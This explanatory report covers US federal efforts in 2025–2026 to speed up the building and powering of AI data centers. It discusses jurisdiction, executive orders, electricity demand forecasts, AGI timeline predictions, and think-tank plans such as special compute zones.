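# US Federal Policy to Speed Up AI Data Centers and Their Power Supply, 2025–2026, and the Role of AGI Expectations

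## What AI data centers need and what the federal government controls

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) want very large ones, which use a great deal of electricity. Since January 2025, the Biden and Trump administrations have both tried to get them built and powered faster. Between them, they have offered federal land, shortened environmental reviews, pushed for new nuclear reactors, kept old power plants open and pressed regulators to change the rules for joining the grid. Officials and companies cite competition with China, economic growth and the energy sources they favor as reasons to hurry. Some also believe that AI as capable as people is only a few years away.

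### Chips and steady power

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training finds good values for the weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. The computer uses them to calculate the answer to a question, one piece of text at a time.

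Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips can do many of these multiplications at once. In a large training run, the chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together, which concentrates electricity demand in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Inference spreads more easily over many sites, and its demand grows with the number of users.

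If each of those GPUs, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them draw 150 megawatts. Developers now plan campuses several times larger, so the usual unit is the gigawatt (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Gigawatts measure the rate of energy use, while total energy used over time is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

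US data centers, both AI and non-AI, used 192 TWh in 2024, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), an overview from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Dividing by 8.76, the reverse of the earlier calculation, gives an average draw of about 22 GW. For comparison, total US generating capacity is about 1,300 GW, according to an earlier report from the service, *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

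Roughly half of a data center's electricity goes to the computing equipment and another 40% to cooling it. Demand is fairly flat, day and night, all year. The chips are expensive and go out of date quickly, so an owner loses money whenever they sit idle, and a power cut can halt a training run. But Lawson and colleagues explain that some data centers could slow their work or switch to backup generators when the grid is under strain. Google has replied that it can do this only to a limited extent, since hospitals and other customers depend on its machines.

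Those hours of strain matter more than the yearly total. The US grid has power to spare in most hours because utilities size it for the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If a utility finds that a new customer would overload the grid at those times, the customer has to wait for new power plants or lines, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. Developers call the whole wait "time to power", and many will take whichever supply comes first.

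Data center developers have three main ways to get power. Most buy it from the local utility. Some sign a contract with a particular power plant, which feeds the grid that the data center draws from. Others build their own plant "behind the meter", connected directly to the data center. These plants are mostly gas-fired, because a gas plant can be built in one to three years if turbines are available. Behind-the-meter power gets a lot of attention but has delivered little so far. By one industry count that Lawson and colleagues cite, about a quarter of planned data center capacity would use it, but only 2 GW, or 2.2% of what developers had announced, was running by mid-2026.

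### Who decides what

It's quite possible for a company to build a 1 GW campus on private land in Ohio, with electricity from the local utility, without any federal official's approval. The county or township decides whether the zoning allows it. A state agency issues the air permit for the backup diesel generators, because states do most of the permitting under the federal Clean Air Act. The utility determines when it can serve the site, and a state commission approves the price. The Congressional Research Service found no federal permit that applies to every such project.

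Washington comes in when the facts change:

- If the campus sits on federal land, the agency that manages the land has to approve it.
- If the company wants a nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license it.
- If the site needs a new interstate gas pipeline, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve the pipeline.
- If construction would fill in certain wetlands or streams, the Army Corps of Engineers must issue a permit.

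Decisions like these can also fall under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of actions before approving them. An agency can skip the detailed study for a categorical exclusion, a class of actions it has found to be usually harmless. Because NEPA covers only federal decisions, shortening its reviews helps a campus on federal land a lot but does very little for the one in Ohio.

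The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which power producers sell to utilities that resell the electricity. States regulate retail sales, local distribution, and which power plants are built and where. The law firm Pillsbury notes that even the largest customers, such as steel mills and refineries, have for decades been treated as retail customers and therefore regulated by the states. FERC has a fallback power to approve the route of certain interstate transmission lines, as JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* mentions, but it has no such power over data centers.

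FERC exerts its influence mainly through grid operators, regional bodies that manage the transmission system and power market for many utilities. The largest is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, including the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. FERC approves PJM's rules and can order changes to them. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to change its rules for data centers that connect directly to power sources, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Energy Regulator's Data Center Order Walks State Power Tightrope* (2025). Since 2003 FERC has also set the terms on which power plants connect to the grid (their "interconnection"). It had no equivalent rule for very large customers, or "large loads", and the federal government and the states disagree over whether it may write one. Most of Texas lies outside FERC's reach because its grid barely trades power with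 its neighbors.

The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep the grid reliable, for instance by requiring a power plant to run past its planned closing date.

States can stop construction. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. Three weeks later, the governor of Texas ordered a pause on data center development until officials had audited every project waiting to connect to the state's grid.

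### What an executive order can and cannot do

Much of the federal policy takes the form of executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. A president can use one to set priorities and deadlines, and to tell agencies to use powers Congress has already given them, such as leasing land or rewriting their NEPA procedures. An order cannot create new powers or appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it.

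Biden's order of January 14, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), illustrates the limits on what a president can order. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy each had to find at least three sites for data centers, but only "if possible", and agencies had to follow the order's principles only as "consistent with applicable law". The order's definition of "agency" also excludes the independent regulators, including FERC and the NRC. Trump, by contrast, addressed the NRC directly in 2025. For FERC, his Secretary of Energy used a statute that allows the Secretary to propose a rule to the commission, which then decides for itself what to do with it.

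State law is the other limit. When Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states" and that only Congress could, through legislation, Energy Central reported. He was mostly right, though a federal agency can sometimes override state rules where Congress has given it the authority. So a president cannot lift the pauses in New York and Texas by order alone.

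### AGI and the dates people have put on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed definition, so two people who predict AGI in the same year can mean different systems. OpenAI's definition has been "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Time noted in January 2025. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he uses in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

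When the federal push began, the heads of the AI companies were predicting AGI or superintelligence at dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away; 3,000 days from then would be about 2032. By January 2025 he expected AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had both said that AI could outsmart humans by 2026. Time, which collected these forecasts, also cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who together gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2027. Hassabis was more cautious than the other executives and still thought in June 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, Fortune (2025) reported.

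Hassabis has since moved closer to the others. In October 2026 he said AGI was two to three years away, which Kanchwala (2026) puts at roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Amodei's forecast has stayed at 2027 to early 2028. He said two to three years at Davos in January 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), perhaps one to two years in January 2026.

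OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the word had become a marketing term.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Professional forecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and by September the best score was 94%. This is decent evidence that the company leaders were not just inventing their forecasts.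 It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Todd checked predictions about test results and company revenue, and he agrees that large effects on employment and GDP have not shown up yet.

Someone who expects AGI around 2028 needs power that can be ready by then. A gas plant started in 2025 or 2026 might be ready in time, but a large reactor started then would not.

### Two different arguments for speed

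AGI-timeline reasoning and race reasoning often appear in the same speech, but they are separate arguments. An invented example of AGI-timeline reasoning is "AGI will probably arrive by 2028, so this site must have 1 GW of power by the end of 2027." An invented example of race reasoning is "China builds power plants much faster than we do, so we must speed up permits or lose our lead in AI."

The first speaker's reason for the deadline depends on AGI arriving soon, while the second speaker's argument depends on competition with China and would hold even if AGI were 30 years off. Some people hold both views, for example that China might reach AGI first and that this could happen by 2028. Many arguments for data centers rely on neither view, such as the hope that they will bring jobs or a new market for coal.

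A deadline alone doesn't show whether a measure was motivated by AGI timelines or by competition. Biden's order called for sites where data centers could be running by the end of 2027, which fits the AGI forecasts of the time fairly well. But the reason given in its opening section is that competitors "are racing to take the lead", which is an argument about competition. Attributing a measure to AGI timelines would take some evidence that officials chose the date because of what they expected AI to be able to do by then.

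### Federal measures, January 2025 to late 2026

- January 14, 2025: Biden orders the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land for AI data centers.
- April 8, 2025: Trump signs orders to support coal power, partly on the ground that AI needs the electricity.
- May 23, 2025: Trump signs four orders to speed up the licensing and building of nuclear reactors.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and Trump orders faster federal permits for data centers.
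- October 23, 2025: Energy Secretary Chris Wright directs FERC to consider a rule on connecting large loads to the transmission system.
- November 24, 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, which is to put the national laboratories' computers and data to work on AI for science.
- December 18, 2025: FERC orders PJM to write rules for data centers that connect directly to power sources.
- March 4, 2026: Trump announces the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by AI companies to pay for the power they need.
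- May 18, 2026: The Department of Energy issues an emergency order that allows PJM to call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort.
- June 18, 2026: FERC tells the grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones.
- July 16, 2026: FERC directs the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, to write standards for data centers and similar loads.
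- July 23, 2026: Trump announces that more than 200 further utilities, developers, cooperatives and states have joined the pledge.

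## Forecasts of electricity demand from AI

Utilities and governments have to commit to power plants and transmission lines years before they know how many data centers will use them, so they rely on forecasts, which differ. In 2026 the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecast that US data centers would use roughly 390 to 800 TWh of electricity in 2030. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), puts the figure at 521 to 843 TWh. Both ranges are far above the 192 TWh used in 2024.

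### Three ways to forecast

Berkeley Lab forecasts demand by counting equipment. Its researchers estimate how many servers and AI chips companies have bought and will buy, subtract those that have worn out, multiply the rest by the power each one draws, and add the power used for cooling and the building's other needs. The earlier Berkeley Lab study, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), notes that this avoids counting projects that haven't yet chosen a power supplier. The method is less reliable for later years, because chip buyers place orders six months to two years ahead and beyond that analysts are guessing at sales.

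Utilities usually forecast data center demand by listing the data centers that have asked for power, judging how likely each one is to be built, and adding the expected demand to their ordinary forecasts. Grid operators combine the figures from their utilities. This method shows planners where demand may appear, which a national chip count can't do. But many of the requests come from developers who have not signed a contract, as the consultancy London Economics International (2025) pointed out in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections*.

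Other forecasters extend a trend in AI computing. Epoch AI, a research group that measures such trends, found that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. The power these runs draw grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.2 a year, because chips became more efficient and longer runs spread the work over more time. The largest run had passed 100 MW when Epoch wrote. Five years of growth at 2.2 times a year would bring 100 MW to about 5 GW, and Epoch's own range for the largest run in 2030 is 4 to 16 GW. At 1.8 times a year, the result would be less than 2 GW, so a small error in the growth rate makes a large difference after five years.

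### From chips to terawatt-hours

London Economics International estimated that an AI chip sold in 2025 needs a little over 1,500 watts, cooling and other equipment included. One million such chips therefore need:

1,000,000 × 1,500 watts = 1.5 GW

If they ran flat out all year, they would use:

1.5 GW × 8,760 hours = 13.1 TWh

The chips run below full power on average, and forecasters have to judge how far below. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their capacity on average and that an idle server still draws 20% of its full power. If a working chip draws full power, the average is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2), or 84% of the maximum, and the million chips use 11 TWh. Servers that answer users' questions need enough capacity for the busiest hour, so they are idle much of the rest of the time. At 20% utilization, average power falls to 36% of the maximum, and the same chips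 use only 4.7 TWh.

Nobody has good measurements of that utilization. Berkeley Lab assumed 40% in its 2024 study, but industry experts said that was too high, and the lab's next study lowered the figure to 20% by 2030. When Smith and colleagues tried 30% for both utilization and idle power, with the same number of chips, their national estimate for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh.

Forecasts in gigawatts can also differ by a factor of two yet imply the same electricity use, because one may count average use and another the capacity of grid connections. A data center asks its utility for a bigger connection than it uses on average, partly to have spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues put average use at about half the connection's capacity, so their figure of 649 TWh a year means an average draw of 74 GW but requires 148 GW of connections.

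### What the forecasters found

Congress requested the 2024 study in the Energy Act of 2020. Shehabi and colleagues found that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 176 TWh in 2023, which was 4.4% of the country's electricity. They projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, depending on how many chips manufacturers ship, how heavily AI servers are used and how efficient the cooling is. The 2026 update adds central estimates of 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030. The 2030 figure would be 11.8% of US electricity, and AI servers alone would account for 55% of data center use by then.

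London Economics International added up the forecasts that grid operators and several large utilities had published by early 2025. The forecasts covered 77% of the US power sector and showed data center demand rising from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030. The starting figure is much lower than Berkeley Lab's average of 22 GW for 2024, probably because many operators don't track existing data centers separately. The growth of about 57 GW is therefore safer to compare with other forecasts than the totals are.

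In January 2025, the think tank RAND published a much steeper projection in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim. If the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially, AI data centers worldwide would need 10 GW more capacity in 2025 alone, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, according to RAND's newsletter *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025). The increase from 2027 to 2030 amounts to nearly 70% a year. For comparison, all the world's data centers had 88 GW of capacity in 2022, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, which also reported RAND's estimate that a single training run might need 8 GW by 2030.

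*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, contains Epoch AI's latest national total. It estimates US power demand from AI at about 5 GW in August 2025 and projects more than 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, forecasts data centers' electricity use worldwide with a method much like Berkeley Lab's. In April 2026 it expected their use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, according to Eco-Business in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), published on November 19, projects 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

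| Forecast | Method | Covers | Figure | As average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues, December 2024 | Equipment count | US, all data centers | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 37–66 GW |
| RAND, January 2025 | Extrapolation | World, AI only | 327 GW of capacity in 2030 | Lower than capacity |
| Grid operators, added up by London Economics International, July 2025 | Mainly connection requests | 77% of US power sector | 65 GW in 2030 | Not given |
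| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Extrapolation | US, AI only | Over 50 GW in 2030 | Not given |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Equipment count | US, all data centers | 649 TWh in 2030 (521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) |
| IEA, November 2026 | Mainly equipment count | World, all data centers | 1,000 TWh in 2030 | 114 GW |

### Which forecasts officials used

The Biden administration used Berkeley Lab's 2024 study to argue for its energy policy. "We can meet this growth with clean energy," Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said in the department's announcement, *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*. A month later, the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) cited a Goldman Sachs paper on AI's power demand as a source on the age of China's regional grids.

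The central document under Trump is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report*, published in July 2025. Trump's grid order of April 8, 2025 had told the department to develop a method for identifying regions that might run short of power. The department said the results were meant to guide federal action, including the emergency orders that keep old plants open.

For data centers, the department drew on eight scenarios from Berkeley Lab, EPRI, McKinsey and S&P Global, which ranged from about 35 to 108 GW of additional load by 2030. It chose 50 GW, close to the median. It divided the 50 GW among the states in proportion to S&P's growth forecasts and added 51 GW of growth from all other customers.

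The department's assumptions about supply were more pessimistic. It assumed that 104 GW of plants would close on schedule and counted only new plants that were very likely to be built, such as those with a signed connection agreement. Under these assumptions, the model projected 100 times as many hours of power shortage in 2030 as today. With no closures, the risk of shortages was still 34 times higher than today.

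According to the section on method, the projected shortfall represents "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", meaning data centers that could not connect. Grid operators would not necessarily let demand grow until it caused blackouts. The department could not easily tell how much data center demand was already in the baseline it had borrowed from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), so it may have counted some of it twice. Analysts questioned the blackout projections soon after publication, as Sercy and Levine (2025) noted in *Resource adequacy*, while agreeing that planners needed to modernize their methods.

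None of these figures depends on AGI arriving by a given date. Smith and colleagues model current trends and deliberately leave out technological breakthroughs. RAND and Epoch AI extrapolate the growth in chips and computing. The Department of Energy appealed to competition, writing of winning "the AI arms race". *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a paper submitted to a workshop on the "post-AGI" era, is a rare case that uses the language of AGI, but its scenarios vary the growth of AI services and the energy computing uses rather than the date AGI arrives.

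Belief in AGI can still affect the forecasts indirectly. If a company orders chips and asks for a 1 GW grid connection because it expects AGI by 2028, the chips appear in the sales data and the connection in the utility's forecast, but neither source records the company's reason.

### Reasons to think the forecasts are too high

Applying for power is cheap, so a developer who wants one campus can apply to several utilities, see which can serve it first and drop the rest. London Economics International, working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, found that developers were doing this. A utility that owns its power plants also has little reason to question these requests, because it earns a return on what it builds, and its other customers may have to pay if the data center never comes. Microsoft, a large buyer of power, accused Georgia Power of overestimating demand from projects that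 had not chosen it as their supplier. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also says that relying on connection requests leads to overestimates.

Duplicate connection requests don't seem to have inflated the national total by much. Utilities discount requests, and some now demand contracts that make the developer pay for unused equipment. Stronger evidence comes from estimates based on equipment counts, which don't use connection requests but show similar growth. Berkeley Lab's 2026 estimate implies that the average draw of US data centers will rise by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, and their connections by about 104 GW. The operators' forecasts rose by 57 GW for three quarters of the country. Forecasts for an individual state can still be badly inflated, since several utilities may each be planning for the same campus.

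In July 2025, London Economics International also doubted that there would be enough chips. It assumed that world production of AI chips would grow by 10.7% a year and calculated that the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could use 63 GW. For US forecasts to be right, 57 GW of that, or more than 90%, would have to be in the United States, which buys slightly less than half of the world's chips. The assumed growth was probably too slow. In the sales data that Smith and colleagues use, shipments of AI chips rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, about 18% a year, and the newer chips draw more power.

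Shortages are nevertheless real. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA lists memory, chip packaging, gas turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks. Because it expects these bottlenecks to hold back construction, it kept its outlook for 2030 close to the one it published in 2025, despite a boom in AI use and investment.

It is less certain how much efficiency gains will reduce demand. The IEA found in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, expects more sudden efficiency gains like the one made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI estimates that an average query uses 0.34 watt-hours, according to the International Telecommunication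 Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. At that rate, 1 GW would power about 70 billion queries a day, so ordinary chat would probably not use all the power of the planned campuses.

The counterargument is that when AI gets cheaper, people use it more and for tasks that need more computing. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that better models make possible uses that can take far more energy. So far, growth in computing has more than offset the energy saved through efficiency, and Smith and colleagues expect this to continue. They don't model an efficiency breakthrough without a matching rise in use, so their estimate could be wrong if one occurred.

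Skeptics can also point to past forecasts that were too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that half of the US grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Data centers, a narrower category, used 1.5% of US electricity in 2006 and 1.8% in 2014, according to Berkeley Lab studies at the time. Companies had moved their work from their own server rooms to large shared facilities, which kept servers busier and used less energy to cool them. Shehabi and colleagues add that utilities have consistently overestimated future demand of all kinds.

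After several flat years, data center electricity use started to rise around 2017, when companies began installing AI servers in large numbers. Some of the earlier energy savings, such as those from moving out of inefficient server rooms, were also one-time gains.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

No agency meters every US data center, so even figures for past electricity use are estimates. Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range it published in December 2024, mainly because market analysts had lowered their estimates of chip shipments and servers answering queries were less busy than expected.

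Growth has since sped up. The 2024 study expected use to rise by 13% to 27% a year until 2028. Smith and colleagues estimate that it rose by 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, and will rise by 29% in 2026, reaching about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures are model estimates based on sales data that stop in autumn 2025. If these estimates are right, US demand is still heading for the middle of the 2024 study's range.

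Forecasters have raised their estimates for 2030. EPRI's estimate is 55–65% higher than the one it made in 2024, according to Rhodium Group. In early 2025, the IEA forecast about 430 TWh for the United States, a third less than Berkeley Lab's current forecast.

Data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, as the IEA had projected, and AI-focused centers used 50% more. The 17% increase is about 70 TWh, or 8 GW of extra average draw, so RAND's estimate of 10 GW of new AI capacity that year was reasonable. RAND's figure of 327 GW for 2030 looks much too high next to the IEA's 1,000 TWh. Even if AI used all of that electricity, 327 GW of capacity would run at only about a third of its maximum.

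The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that total US electricity use will grow by close to 2% in 2026, or roughly 80 TWh, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry. Berkeley Lab's model has data centers adding 68 TWh. That would leave only about 12 TWh of growth for all other uses, so Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2026 may be somewhat high.

The forecasts that NERC gathers from utilities and grid operators do worse on this test. The latest set, which Smith and colleagues used to calculate data centers' share, implies that total US demand will grow by about 5% a year from 2024 to 2030. Two thirds of that growth would come from customers other than data centers.

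## Think-tank plans for building AI infrastructure in the United States

Between June 2024 and July 2025, several US think tanks and one former OpenAI researcher published plans for building AI data centers in the United States. Most of them start from the steep growth in AI's power use, treat electricity as the main obstacle, and propose federal action to remove it. They give different reasons for building quickly. Of the longer plans, only the researcher's explicitly depends on AGI arriving soon.

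### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner spent about a year at OpenAI before the company fired him. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about how soon AGI might come and what the United States should do about it. One chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, covers data centers and power. A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together on one job.

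Aschenbrenner extrapolates from the computing used for the largest training runs, which had been growing about tenfold every two years. He assumes that power use grows at the same rate and that each chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100 needs 1 kilowatt. The largest cluster would then need 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW, more than 20% of US electricity production, around 2030. He thinks AGI will probably require a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and his trend reaches $100 billion in about 2028. The trillion-dollar cluster he projects for 2030 might be for superintelligence.

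He would power all this with natural gas. He estimates that 100 GW would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could finish in ten months if each drilled three a month. The gas plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build, though he concedes that getting enough turbines is harder. In a single sentence on legal changes, he calls for exemptions from NEPA, federal permitting of transmission lines, power to override utility regulation, and federal authority to open up land and rights of way.

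His argument for building at home and quickly depends on AGI. He writes that the clusters companies are now planning "may well be the clusters AGI and superintelligence are trained and run on". If they are in the Gulf states, he argues, a dictator could seize them, or a thief could pass the model weights to China. He writes that "we don't have that kind of time" for environmental reviews and permits that stretch to a decade. He says he would prefer clean energy, so his case for gas would be much weaker without the short deadline.

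Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, credits Aschenbrenner with spotting the power constraint about six months before the consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its headline numbers. But his power projections look much too high. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, while his trend requires 3.2. Starting from 100 MW in 2024, the slower rate gives about 15 GW in 2030 instead of 100 GW. Dubach also reports that lead times for the largest gas turbines have reached six years, so someone who orders now can no longer get a gas plant in two years. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the outcome because he runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund with big bets on power generation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

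### Special compute zones

The most detailed legal plan came from the Institute for Progress, an innovation-policy think tank in Washington. It announced a three-part series, *Compute in America* (2024), in the same month as Aschenbrenner's essay. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second and third parts.

In the second part, from October 2024, Fist and Datta explain why training requires bigger clusters as it grows, which they estimate it does fivefold a year. A developer can use a smaller cluster by keeping its chips busier or training for longer, but beyond about 14 months it would do better to start later with newer chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that these two measures together could cut the necessary cluster size by a factor of 11 at most, which offsets only 18 months of growth. Fist and Datta therefore expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have around a million chips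 and draw 5 GW.

They also estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 130 GW more power by 2030, while US generation was on course to grow by only 30 GW. They concluded that, on that path, most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad. This compares global demand with US supply, so it doesn't show that the United States would lose its lead. But even half of that demand would be more than twice the expected growth in US supply.

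The third part, a policy playbook from early 2025, proposes "special compute zones", where the government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. Suitable places include federal land, the surroundings of nuclear plants, areas with good geothermal resources, and the sites of closing coal plants, which already have grid connections. In return, companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign states. The Institute for Progress reasons that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, so the government should make security a condition of fast access to power, which they all want.

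Its main legal tools are these:

- **Defense Production Act, Title I.** The president could put data centers' orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of other customers' orders.
- **Defense Production Act, Title III.** The government could lend to power projects "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta think this might allow agencies to waive NEPA reviews and even override state zoning. They admit that it would break with current practice.
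- **Categorical exclusions.** The Department of Energy can't pay out certain loans until a NEPA review ends, so a reactor developer has to fund years of design and site work alone. An exclusion for such early work would let the department pay in stages.
- **National security exemptions.** The Secretary of Defense could exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act, for example.

Ben Della Rocca, who led the drafting of Biden's January 2025 order, warned in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, a joint interview with Fist and Datta, that these shortcuts could slow a project down. If the legal case for using a national security power isn't airtight, opponents can sue and win an injunction, and the project may finish later than it would have under ordinary review. One of the playbook's tools, an emergency exception to NEPA procedure, was part of White House regulations that the Trump administration soon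 rescinded.

The Institute for Progress summed up its deadline as "5 GW Clusters in 5 Years". It based that deadline on the growth in training and on companies' reported plans, including a 5 GW supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted by 2028, and did not use a forecast of AGI. Fist came closest to such a forecast in the interview when saying that AI companies believe their models could "reshape the global balance of economic and military power" within a few years, and that if they are right, the models need protection. The host, Jordan Schneider, was the one who brought up AGI, replying to a point about lawsuits under a later administration that the data centers would already be standing and "We'll have AGI by then."

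### Nuclear hubs and shorter proposals

The CSIS report on electricity and AI, published in 2025 with funding from OpenAI, calls electricity the "binding constraint" on US computing. Its best evidence is an estimate that the capacity US power plants can dependably deliver at peak times has stagnated and may even have fallen. Total generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, while coal plants have closed. PJM counts on 84% of a coal plant's capacity at peak times, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's, and CSIS applied those percentages nationwide to make its estimate.

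CSIS gives separate advice for the years before and after 2030. Until 2030, it expects new supply to come mostly from gas, solar and battery projects that developers have already planned, and it says the government can mainly help by removing obstacles. The government could use emergency powers to speed up permits and transmission lines around northern Virginia, where data centers wait up to seven years for power. For the 2030s, CSIS wants "nuclear computation hubs", each pairing a 2 GW data center with at least 2 GW of reactors. The Department of Energy would sign contracts to buy power from new reactors, then pass those contracts on to technology companies and utilities. The target is to have 10 GW of new nuclear plants under construction by 2030.

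This reasoning is about winning a "global race for AI" and keeping a lasting advantage in electricity, and it includes no date for AGI. A program that delivers most of its power in the 2030s would make little sense as a response to AGI in 2028. CSIS also doubted that the government would need emergency orders to keep many coal plants open, since their owners were already postponing closures for commercial reasons.

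In a December 2024 memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a nonprofit that former Google chief Eric Schmidt set up, wanted agencies to enforce strict deadlines for environmental reviews of energy projects within two years. The Foundation for American Innovation warned in *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) that computing would move offshore if permits and strained grids delayed it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) paired US leadership in computing with diplomacy abroad. It called vast computing power the current path to "breakthrough" AI capabilities, an assumption about how AI improves, but gave no date for reaching them.

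### Proposals that reappeared in federal policy

The proposals and Biden's order overlap most clearly on the use of federal land. Aschenbrenner called for it in June 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation did so on December 17, and Biden's order followed four weeks later. An order involving so many agencies probably takes longer than four weeks to draft, so officials were likely already working on it when the foundation's paper appeared. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that building on Defense and Energy Department land avoids many state and local permits. He also started from the same growth in training that the Institute for Progress did, and spoke of getting more gigawatts onto the grid by 2028. The interview shows that an official was in contact with two advocates, but it took place after Biden had signed the order.

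The playbook can't have shaped that order either, because it came out afterwards. Fist and Datta objected that the order had no full plan for speeding up permits or dealing with the turbine shortage, that its clean-power requirement ruled out the gas plants companies needed first, and that its security conditions were too weak. They addressed their recommendations to Trump, as did a shorter version, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*.

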